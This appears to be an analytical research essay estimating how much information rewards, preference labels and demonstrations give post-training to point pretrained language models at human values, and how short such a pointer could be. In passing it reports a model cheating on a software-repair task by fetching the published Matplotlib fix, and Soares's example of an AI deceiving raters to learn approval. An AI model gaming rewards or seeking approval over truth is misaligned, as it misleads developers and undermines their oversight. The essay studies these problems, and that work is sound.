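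Pretraining makes the D × ν term negligible only if it brings ν very close to zero. With a billion situations and a ν of 0.01, D × ν is 10 million, while the precision term is only 10. The two terms become equal when ν falls to one part in 100 million. This is again a worst case, and real objectives have patterns that let a model generalise across many situations. If honesty works in much the same way in a million conversations, nobody needs to settle each one separately. The bound is most worrying for objectives that require unrelated judgements in many unusual situations.

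The agents in the theorem also agree only about estimates, so an AI could agree with people about exactly how dishonest a reply is and still send it. Nayebi notes that an objective can be defined to identify the best action, but even then the theorem only gets the agents to agree on that action, not to take it. Exchanging all the required bits would therefore not weaken MIRI's first argument.

Nayebi concludes that developers should keep M small, and in a follow-up paper proposes corrigibility as a suitable target. The proposal has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, last, doing the task. By the table's arithmetic, five objectives take only 50 bits. But MIRI's researchers think corrigibility is hard to instil because it conflicts with the kind of thinking that makes an AI good at achieving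 goals. One commenter on Nayebi's post accepted that the mathematics achieves what people want, but thought the challenge was getting an actual AI to have those priorities.

### A pointer nobody can recognise

A pointer to human values could be almost as short as a four-digit PIN, which takes about 13 bits to write down, but developers have no equally simple way to tell when they have found the right one. Someone who has forgotten a PIN can try all 10,000 possibilities until the lock opens. To check a candidate pointer, developers have to compare its verdicts with the right ones, including verdicts on situations that nobody has met, and if they already had all of those, they wouldn't need the pointer.

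Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that no training data can fully define the boundaries of a category like "good", because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would need serious moral argument to decide them. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* compares the problem to teaching a machine addition without knowing what addition is in general. Someone who knows only that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 will struggle to choose good training examples or to test whether the machine has learned the right rule.

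More feedback can favour the wrong pointer. Soares recalled an old example in which an AI is trying to work out whether its objective is what humans value or what humans give a thumbs-up. It tests this by constructing something that looks good to people but isn't. People rate it highly, so the AI concludes that its objective is the thumbs-up. The test did distinguish between the two objectives, but people gave the wrong answer even though they answered as well as they could.

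Rare differences in behaviour are hard to find, even when people would judge them correctly. If a wrong goal changes behaviour in one conversation in a million, testers who pick conversations at random will need about a million to see it once. Nayebi proves a related result for agents with limited computing power that learn about one another by sampling. In some cases, agents whose priors differ by ν need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start a useful conversation. Nayebi recommends concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm, which helps if people can guess which situations those are.

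Barnett replied that developers don't need a pointer to everything people would value after ideal reflection. One commenter thought much of the disagreement came from using "human values" to mean both those ideal values and what people say when asked. Barnett agreed that the more ambitious target was harder, but noted that Yudkowsky had recommended building AIs for limited tasks first. An AI that helps cure cancer has to avoid killing patients and causing other serious side effects, but it doesn't have to work out what an ideal civilisation would want. Its users can also question it about a plan before approving it.

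People can also point to a process without knowing its results. Soares thought the right general answer to the difficulty of describing goodness was probably to tell the AI to do what careful people would endorse after enough thought. He thought this might work if the pointer reached real, careful humans, but worried that it could lead somewhere much worse if it reached a language model's imperfect imitation of them, because small errors in the imitation's reasoning about values would build up.

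Finally, developers can look for evidence besides verdicts. RogerDearnaley thinks psychopathic traits are fairly easy to spot inside a model, because they produce activations that match those produced by text that human psychopaths wrote. That would help rule out some bad candidates even when nobody knows the right answer to a test question. It would help less with a goal that has no recognisable human counterpart.

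These replies work well for limited tasks whose results people can check, but less well for an AI that makes decisions nobody can evaluate, which is the case that worries MIRI. Training might still give such an AI the right goal without anyone being able to confirm it, as Wentworth accepted when he proposed alignment by default. The search argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that developers could know they had succeeded than to think they would fail.

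### Where the two views part

The two sides agree that a language model can represent a great deal of what people value. They disagree on four points:

1. How much information post-training supplies. Critics emphasise how little a single reward or comparison carries, while supporters of the pointer view also count demonstrations, written principles and the many judgements a model can make from them.

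2. How much information is needed. If a few dozen bits can change what a pretrained model pursues, then even a thin signal may be enough. If the important traits are missing from the model, developers will have to supply a much longer description.

3. Which of several similar concepts the feedback selects. The intended goal may be the most natural one for the model to learn, or a close substitute may fit the same feedback and have a higher prior.

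4. How exact the selection must be, and whether it lasts. Supporters think that roughly human-level values could be good enough, especially if people can keep correcting the AI. Critics expect small errors to become disastrous in a much more capable system, and doubt that it would let anyone correct them.

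## How much information post-training supplies

A developer who only tells a model whether its answer passed can convey at most 1 bit, and usually less. If the model passes with probability p, a pass carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average over many attempts is the entropy of the result:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model that succeeds half the time gets one full bit of information from each pass/fail result. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, the success carries 6.6 bits, but each of the 99 failures carries less than 0.015, so the average is only 0.08 bits per attempt.

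A demonstration works differently because it contains the right answer. If a question has one right answer and the model assigns it probability p, seeing that answer always provides −log₂ p bits.

| How often the model succeeds | Bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Bits from a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

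If the model shows a behaviour once in 1,000 attempts, a demonstration of it carries almost 900 times as much information as a reward. Once the model nearly always succeeds, the reward carries more, because it can still reveal the occasional failure.

Many current training methods lose some of this already small amount of information. They have the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforce the attempts that did better than the group's average, so a group in which every attempt fails has no effect. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail 85 per cent of the time. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes software that discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

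### Comparisons by people who disagree

A preference comparison also has two possible results, but people often choose the answer that the developers would have rejected. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on training models with people's choices between summaries, estimated that its training labels matched the researchers' own judgement 73 per cent of the time. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one before anyone labels the pair, a label of that quality provides

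1 − H(0.73) ≈ 0.16 bits.

At that rate, 50,000 comparisons carry about 8,000 bits, the same as 1,000 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. This is only an illustration, since 50,000 is an assumed number and real comparisons vary in difficulty.

The figure also depends on what counts as a correct label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, that rate of agreement would imply a higher accuracy, with each labeller right about 84 per cent of the time. Each label would then carry 0.36 bits, and 50,000 of them about 18,000. If the labellers make the same mistakes, for example because they all prefer confident answers, the labels carry less information than this about what the developers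 want.

The developers' judgement is noisy too. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time, though this rose to about 95 per cent when they discussed the comparisons. A label that is right 95 per cent of the time carries 0.71 bits, more than four times as much as one that is right 73 per cent of the time. Taking the majority view of three labellers helped less, raising agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. By the same formula, the majority label carries 0.22 bits, while using the three labels on different pairs could supply 0.43 bits in total.

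All these figures are upper limits on how much information the labels provide about a goal, since even a correct label may not distinguish a model whose goal is accuracy from one whose goal is approval.

### What small adapters show

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, applied this kind of counting to whole training runs. It estimated that reinforcement learning provides about 1 bit per episode. One run on the MATH set of mathematics problems used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model had at most about 320,000 bits to learn from. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, which comes to 5.3 million episodes, or about 5.3 million bits.

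The argument for 1 bit per episode is based on how the training algorithm changes the weights. The algorithm calculates which change would make the episode more likely, then multiplies that change by the *advantage*, a number that measures how much better the episode went than expected. An episode may run to thousands of tokens, but the model generated them, so they contain no new information about what its developers reward. That information comes only from the advantage, which carries at most log₂ B bits if it can take B different values, and so at most 1 bit if it can take two.

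This limit applies to policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that most laboratories use for language models. Thinking Machines note that an algorithm might learn much more from each episode if it also trained the model to predict what happens in its environment. Xiaomi's training doesn't do this, since it computes the loss only on text the model generates. A tool's error message can affect what the model does next, but the model isn't trained to predict the message.

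Thinking Machines then checked whether a very small change to the model could hold everything it learned. An *adapter* leaves the pretrained weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces each weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a fixed number and A and B are much smaller matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest setting, A is a single row and B is a single column, so together they contain 8,192 numbers.

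Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, in reinforcement learning on mathematics. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the MATH run has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten for every bit of reward. In supervised training on worked examples, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the dataset became too large for them. One would expect this difference if examples carry far more information than rewards.

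It is weaker evidence about the number of bits, though. In a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), Gernitis trained a small model on MATH with three kinds of feedback: one reward per answer, one per reasoning step, and one per token from a larger teacher model. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in all three cases. With one reward per answer, for instance, it reached 55.0 per cent accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 55.3. If the size of the adapter had to match the information in the feedback, the per-token rewards should have needed the largest adapter.

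Gernitis concluded that the way training proceeds limits adapters more than how much information the reward carries. Each run contained only 1,600 attempts, so even per-token rewards may not have supplied enough information to fill the smallest adapter. Either way, a small adapter's success can't show how much information the feedback carried. Other researchers have since got large gains in mathematics by training only 13 parameters, and a few parameters can change behaviour a lot when the model already has the skill.

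### Information per unit of computation

In an analysis for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning compares even less favorably with pretraining when computation is taken into account. Pretraining provides about 3 bits per token, but an episode of long reasoning takes more than 10,000 tokens and provides at most 1 bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. Tasks that would take a skilled person an hour or two may require a million tokens, which reduces the rate to a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computation than pretraining.

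More recent figures fall inside that range. *MiMo-V2.6* reports an average of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt. If an attempt uses 130,000 tokens and provides 1 bit, pretraining at 3 bits per token would provide about 390,000 times as much information from the same number of tokens.

Ord calls these numbers upper limits because a model may learn less from either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit, and a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord's work on scaling, adds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the method has probably become considerably more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

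Reinforcement learning has nevertheless been very successful, and Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind once hoped that a program trained on one Atari game would learn the next one faster, but found that training on one usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers everything people write about. If Ord is right, the scarcity of reward information will matter mainly in areas that the developers didn't train on, which is also where problems would arise according to the argument about AI risk.

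Beren Millidge, the AI researcher who wrote the speculative July 2026 post on reinforcement learning's inefficiency, has a different explanation: the few bits in a reward all concern the task, while most pretraining bits do not. He points out that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. Training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token also works less well than rewarding them, even though it provides a much denser signal.

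Millidge still accepts that rewards carry few bits. They can teach a base model behavior close to what it already does, but they couldn't teach it English from scratch. This is why laboratories increasingly train the model on large amounts of text resembling the task before reinforcement learning, so that it succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative.

This is a good answer to why rewards improve skills so quickly. For goals, however, the answer depends heavily on an assumption Millidge states in a footnote, that the reward correctly specifies what the developers want. If it doesn't, a bit can be pure signal about the reward and contain no information about what the developers want.

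Xiaomi ran into this problem when it rewarded models for repairing software. In one task, the model was supposed to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library, but it downloaded a newer version and read the published fix. If the reward depended only on tests of the final code, this would receive the same reward as a real repair. Xiaomi had an AI agent search the training environments for such loopholes, closed the ones it found, and cancelled the reward for any attempt that a grader confirmed as cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent of attempts, which could still mean several hundred in a training step of 25,000.

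Developers can compensate for random mistakes in the feedback by collecting more labels, but more labels don't help with a loophole. Each time the model exploits the loophole undetected, the wrong goal becomes more likely, as in Soares's thumbs-up example.

What a model learns also depends on the choice of tasks. In Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, 68 per cent of the tasks were coding, 13 per cent design, 12 per cent general tool use, 4 per cent cybersecurity and 3 per cent following the context. A model could learn every available bit from these rewards and still learn very little about when to be honest with someone who would rather not hear the truth.

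### How far selection moves a model

Researchers often measure post-training by how much the model's behaviour changes, which is easier to calculate than how much information the feedback conveyed. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* between the new model π and the original model π₀. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give an answer than the original was, averaged over answers from the new model. The result is in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and in *nats* (about 1.44 bits each) if it is the natural logarithm.

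The simplest way to select better behaviour doesn't involve training at all. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes n answers and a scoring program keeps the best. To see how far this moves the model, give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank, but the best of n has probability density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the natural logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives

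log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

Choosing the best of 16 answers moves the model by up to 2.6 bits, the best of 1,024 by up to 8.6, and the best of a million by up to 18.5. Each additional bit requires about twice as many samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had long treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. However many samples the scorer sees, it can at most make the better answer certain, a change of 1 bit. The formula is accurate when n is not too large and each possible answer is very unlikely, which is usually true of long answers.

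Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence, so that the model keeps its existing abilities. If r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty, Beirami and colleagues give the ideal result as

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

This has the same form as updating on evidence, with the original model as the prior. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and β is 0.1. Training to the ideal result multiplies the odds of passing by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises a success rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 96 per cent. An answer the original model could never give stays impossible, whatever its reward.

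However, KL divergence doesn't measure how much information the developers supplied. Suppose a base model gives one in 10,000 answers in French, and post-training makes it always answer in French without changing anything else. The KL divergence is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, per answer. Over a million answers, that adds up to 13.3 million bits, although the instruction "answer in French" is only three words long.

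KL divergence can also be tiny when the change is important. If a model betrays its user in one conversation in a million and training removes that behaviour entirely, the KL divergence is about 1.4 millionths of a bit per conversation. A developer could therefore keep KL divergence very low and still not know whether training had affected the behaviour that mattered most.

### Post-training in 2026

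Laboratories now spend far more on post-training than they did when the argument about thin feedback was developed. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo model. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 problems, about 25,000 in all, and processed between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens. A timeline in the report covers 30 steps, or about 750,000 attempts and roughly 100 billion tokens, which is still only about 0.3 per cent of the model's 30 trillion pretraining tokens.

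Some specialised models devote a much larger share of their computation to post-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced a coding model whose post-training used more computation than the pretraining of its base model. The company had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold from the previous version. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the newsletter post *Model Drop* (2026) puts post-training at 85 per cent of total computation. Cursor adapts base models to one kind of work, so its proportions may not be typical of a general assistant.

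Reinforcement learning's share of training computation may keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained chess models of up to 680 million parameters, varying how computation was split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning tended to increase with the total budget when models were measured on solving a puzzle on the first attempt. When they were measured on solving it at least once in 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped less, and more pretraining was often the better use of computation.

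More computation doesn't necessarily mean more information. At 1 bit per attempt, Xiaomi's 750,000 attempts carry about a seventh as much information as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million, because most of the extra computation went into longer attempts. If Cursor had spent its entire 85 per cent on rewards that were 390,000 times less informative per unit of computation than pretraining, those rewards would have provided about 1/70,000 as much information as pretraining.

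Better grading raises the maximum somewhat. For many coding tasks, Xiaomi had an AI grader compare the attempts in a group and rank those that passed the tests by quality. Ranking 16 attempts with no ties can provide log₂(16!), or about 44 bits, compared with at most 16 bits from 16 separate pass/fail grades. This nearly threefold increase is useful but far too small to close a gap of several hundred thousand.

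Demonstrations and documents add much more information, because every token carries some. Thinking Machines estimated that language-model datasets typically carry about 1 bit per token, so a 500-token demonstration carries about as much information as 3,000 of the noisy preference comparisons described above. People also write many demonstrations. According to *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay from June 2026, at least hundreds of human experts work on each skill that laboratories train, writing example answers and grading criteria and explaining their reasoning.

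The table compares rough totals, using 1 bit per attempt for rewards and 1 to 3 bits per token for text.

| Source | Amount | Approximate ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons, 73% accurate | 50,000 comparisons | 8,000 |
| Thinking Machines' MATH run | 320,000 attempts | 320,000 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 30 steps | 750,000 attempts | 750,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million attempts | 5.3 million |
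| Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs | 14 million tokens | 14 to 42 million |
| Pretraining of MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 trillion tokens | 30 to 90 trillion |

Anthropic's stories alone may carry more bits than all of R1-Zero's rewards. Many of those bits concern names, plots and wording, so the stories have the same weakness as pretraining text in Millidge's argument. But the writers chose the subject, and unlike a score of 0 or 1, a story can show why a character refuses a bribe.

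AI-generated labels need a separate calculation. Suppose the written principles in Constitutional AI fill a page of 500 words, and a model uses them to label a million comparisons. The labels could carry up to a million bits, but the page contains only about 2,000 bits, at 3 bits per token. Any other information in the labels comes from the labelling model, which learned most of it in pretraining. Supporters of the pointer view can fairly count this information as useful, but the labels will also contain the labelling model's systematic errors, which a million labels correct no better than a thousand. The same is true when a model trains on a teacher's token-by-token probabilities, as Xiaomi's models do after reinforcement learning.

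The claim that post-training supplies very few bits is true of rewards and human comparisons but not of post-training as a whole. Even the 8,000 bits from noisy comparisons would be far more than a 30-bit pointer requires, if enough of them helped distinguish the intended goal from its rivals. Critics have a stronger argument when they question how many of those bits help make that distinction.

### Measuring the bits that concern a goal

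None of these totals answers that question, but an experiment could. Researchers would write 1,024 different sets of priorities for an assistant and choose one at random, so specifying the choice would take 10 bits. They would then give a pretrained model feedback that follows the chosen set, and ask judges who had seen only the trained model's behaviour in new situations to identify the set. If the judges were always right, all 10 bits would have reached them. If they were right half the time and their mistakes were spread evenly over the other sets, about 4 bits would have.

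Repeating this with different amounts and kinds of feedback would show how many bits about goals each comparison, reward or page of principles supplies. Some of the sets would have to differ only in situations outside the training data. If the judges identified more of the goal as feedback increased, the obstacle would have been a shortage of bits, which developers could overcome by collecting more feedback. If their success levelled off while several sets were still possible, more feedback of the same kind wouldn't help, and the choice among those sets would depend on the model's prior.

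## How little information changes what a pretrained model does

Fifty thousand noisy comparisons carry about 8,000 bits. Whether that is a lot depends on how many bits it takes to change what a pretrained model does. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to measure this by looking for the shortest programs that could make pretrained models score well on three ordinary tasks.

### An argument about 1,000 examples

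Their work grew out of the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023) after turning a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 training examples. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

Critics tried to test the idea that a pretrained model already has the abilities it needs. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) reasoned that, if so, a few examples should be enough to reach the model's best performance. They found that on many tasks performance kept improving with more training. Lambert made a similar criticism. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) retrained only a model's output layer, which turns its internal activations into predictions. This wasn't enough for reasoning tasks such as grade-school mathematics,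 so they concluded that learning to reason is more than superficial.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues thought the two sides were arguing over undefined terms. In their version, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks have high complexity from scratch, C(T_δ), but low complexity given a pretrained model, C(T_δ | θ), where δ is the target score. This allows for Raghavendra's result, because the last few points of performance may take far more information than the first fifty. As for Chen's result, retraining the output layer produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives, so its failure is weak evidence of what a better method could do.

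They don't say how short a program has to be to count as superficial, because they found no principled cut-off. Their hypothesis is also about many tasks, not all, so caring about a user's interests could be an exception.

### Three kinds of program

Since the shortest program can't be computed, the researchers built a large number of programs and kept the best score at each length. A *prompt program* puts a few worked examples in front of each question, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and doesn't change the weights. A *data program* contains training examples and trains the model on them before answering. An *adapter program* contains an already trained adapter, usually stored at 16 bits per number.

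The prompts and training examples are compressed using the model's own predictions, so an example the model already predicts well adds very little to the program's length.

Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training data in the middle and adapters at the longest.

All the lengths are upper bounds, and some are very loose. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store all its weights again. But the whole training set compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that contained the data and repeated the training should reach the same score with less than a thousandth of the length.

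### From 4,000 bits to 25 million

The table gives the main results for Olmo3, a family of open models. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches a human one.

| Base model and task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
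| Olmo3-7B, English to French | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | about 5 million | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | about 25 million | 68.5%, its best |

Without adaptation, none of the base models scored above 29.6 per cent on GSM8K, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.6 on translation. The program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent is 545 bytes long, about the size of 90 words of plain text.

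Most of those bytes are probably ordinary code. The script that runs a prompt program takes 3,704 bits by itself. If the two shortest programs in the table used prompts, as most programs of that length did, the compressed prompts took only 654 bits for mathematics and 288 for translation. Part of the improvement may come from showing the model what to do, since a base model given a question may continue with more questions instead of an answer.

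Going from 72.2 to 78.4 per cent took about 275 times as many bits, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. So the number of bits needed depends heavily on how good the result has to be. The 8,000 bits from noisy comparisons would cover the shortest programs in the table, but the 5-million-bit program needs about 600 times as many.

Post-training reduces the number of bits needed afterwards because, in effect, it has already put most of the needed information into the weights. Olmo3-7B needs about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score before post-training, whereas afterwards, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changes the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data included training examples for both GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the drop in bits needed.

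The figures for base models are the relevant ones for the argument about feedback. A post-trained model has already received the feedback whose sufficiency is in dispute, so the 10,000 bits leave out most of the feedback it needed.

### Thirteen numbers

An even smaller change can have a large effect. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adjusting 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits at 16 bits each. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 76 to 91 per cent. With 120 numbers, it reached 95 per cent.

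Their method starts from the directions in which each weight matrix W already has its strongest effect. It changes W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W, and the small matrices P₁ to P_u contain fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only v₁ to v_u, and many layers of the network can share the same values. The 13 numbers therefore control how strongly the network mixes patterns already in its weights. A complete program would also need code to apply these numbers, so it would be longer than 208 bits by the measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues.

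Finding the numbers took much more information than storing them. The model went through 7,500 problems three times and made four attempts at each problem every time, or 90,000 attempts in all. At most one bit per attempt, the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits.

This worked much better with reinforcement learning than with supervised training on worked solutions. Supervised training reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes the model reproduce every detail of a solution, including details irrelevant to getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, those details vary between attempts and tend to cancel out, while whatever earns the reward accumulates.

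Worked examples can still be an efficient way to specify a task. A data program stores the examples and trains all of the model's weights on them, and at medium lengths this beat adapters. Supervised training works poorly only when the result has to fit into a few numbers.

One reason to be careful with the 15-point gain is that it is measured from a starting score of 76 per cent, and the same model scored higher elsewhere. For their experiments on harder mathematics, Morris and colleagues took the untrained model's results from an earlier project, where it scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K. With 13 trained numbers, it scored 91.8 per cent in those experiments, a gain of less than 4 points. The difference between the two starting scores may come from details such as the prompt or the required answer format, and training could be correcting for the same details.

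The gains on harder problems are more convincing, although the scores before training also come from the earlier project. Across six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 per cent when training adjusted 13 numbers, and to 55.2 per cent when it adjusted all 7.6 billion. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition for American school students, the score rose from 3.3 to 16 per cent, or from about one of the 30 problems to about five.

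The other reason is that the model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the 208 bits add to whatever that training supplied. Results for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which appears to be a base model specialised in mathematics, suggest that this earlier training matters. With 196 numbers, the instruction-tuned model got 87 per cent of its improvement from full training, while the mathematics model got only 29 per cent of its own. The two models differ in other ways, so instruction tuning may not be the whole explanation.

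Larger models needed fewer numbers to come close to the results of full training. This is good evidence for the pointer view, which predicts that a receiver that already has more information needs a shorter message. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

Morris and colleagues think the knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the model, so that training only has to change its style, for example by making it write longer answers. They also warn that they tested only mathematics. A model that already knows how to solve a problem may need little training to write out its working, but getting it to put honesty before approval is a different kind of change.

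### From skills to goals

Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe their models as "adapted" to a task instead of "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety research. Their measurements don't include the resources needed to find each program.

Their definition of a task could in principle cover a goal. A task consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring outputs. For a goal, the inputs would be situations the model might face, and the rule would score how well its actions served the goal. GSM8K comes with correct answers and translation with human versions to compare against, but there is no comparable reference for human values.

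A program's average score also depends on how likely each situation is. If scores range from 0 to 1 and a program behaves well in everyday conversations but disastrously in one situation in a million, the disaster lowers its average by at most a millionth. The program could be very short and still get an almost perfect score. To measure anything useful about a goal, researchers would have to give rare but important situations much more weight than they have in everyday use.

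IFEval is the test closest to a goal, because following instructions is part of what developers want from an assistant. Olmo3-7B also needed its longest program to reach its best score on IFEval, about five times as long as the one for mathematics. This is only weak evidence against very short pointers, because both lengths are upper bounds and could exceed the shortest possible lengths by different amounts.

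### The elephant

Some people think models' internals give more direct evidence that pointers can be short. When researchers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, it sometimes starts to behave badly in general, and one or a few directions in its activations often control the change. A LessWrong commenter took this to mean that a model's understanding of morality occupies a very small part of its internal space, and that human values might therefore be simple.

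The remark that a model may have only one direction for "elephant" was a reply to this argument. A direction can trigger a concept without containing it, and we can't infer from the number of directions how many examples a mind would need to learn what goodness or an elephant is.

The first commenter admitted having been "a bit glib". The direction only indicates how good something is, while the model's concept of goodness is in the weights that the direction acts on. Those weights are limited, since a model with 8 billion parameters fits into 8 gigabytes, which must also hold everything else it learned. The commenter also guessed that fewer than ten factors would explain most of the differences in how people judge actions, and suggested measuring what fraction of a model's weights is used to represent a concept.

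The 8-gigabyte limit doesn't help much, because it is eight times another commenter's one-gigabyte guess for human values as a whole. The reply is more useful for clarifying that turning up a direction for goodness can make a model act on its own idea of goodness but can't correct that idea. If the idea is wrong about a thousand unrelated questions, someone has to supply a correction for each.

Specifying a direction in a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions takes 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. A program could specify a direction for kindness in fewer bits by calculating the average difference between the model's activations on a few sentences about kind acts and a few about cruel ones. It would need to store only the sentences and a short script. This is probably the best illustration of how a pointer can be short, but it works only as well as the model already distinguishes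 kindness from cruelty.

### Measuring the length of a goal

An experiment could measure a goal's conditional description length, C(G | θ), more directly. Researchers would start with a base model and three goals:

1. A goal that is common in human writing, such as telling people unwelcome truths.
2. A goal that is rare in it, such as being comfortable with being switched off.
3. An invented goal that ranks 20 considerations in a random order.

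The researchers use the invented goal to test the method. The ranking takes only about 61 bits to specify, so if the shortest program for it were 2,000 bits long, they would know that most of the length was overhead.

People would then judge how well different actions served each goal in several thousand situations. The researchers would use some of the situations to build prompt, data and adapter programs of many lengths. They would test the programs on two sets of new situations, one similar to those used to build the programs and one very different, and record the best score at each length.

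If a few hundred bits beyond the overhead were enough for the first goal in both sets, that would strongly support the pointer view. If a few hundred bits were enough in familiar situations but unfamiliar ones required millions, the short programs would have taught the model habits that only resembled the goal. If the second goal needed a much longer program than the first, that would suggest that pretraining hadn't supplied the necessary concept.

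The researchers should also count all the feedback they used while looking for each program.

### Estimates in the meantime

Without such measurements, people have tried to estimate the answer. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, the LessWrong post that led to the exchange about elephants, argues that human values are learnable only because evolution routed human motivation through a few simple channels. Its calculation uses a result from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

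In that paper, a learner watches an expert, such as a driver, and tries to do equally well. The expert is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features. For a driver these might include speed and the distance to other cars. The learner knows the features but not the weights. If there are k features, the learner will probably do almost as well as the expert after watching m demonstrations, where

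m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/q).

Here ε is how far the learner may fall short of the expert, q is the chance that it falls shorter than that, and γ determines how far ahead the expert looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The post sets ε to 0.1 and q to 0.05, which gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| How far ahead the expert looks | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
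| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion demonstrations, but that the problem might be solvable if the number were about 200 times smaller. However, the formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough even in unfavourable cases, not the minimum a learner needs. That minimum could be far lower, particularly for a learner that already has a good idea of the weights.

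The formula is also of little use for estimating the length of a pointer. Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner already knows the features, as in the pointer view. Specifying 1,000 weights at 10 bits each would take 10,000 bits, and specifying 10 weights would take 100 bits. Both are much smaller than the numbers in the table. The calculation is still useful for showing that 100 times as many features require somewhat more than 100 times as many demonstrations.

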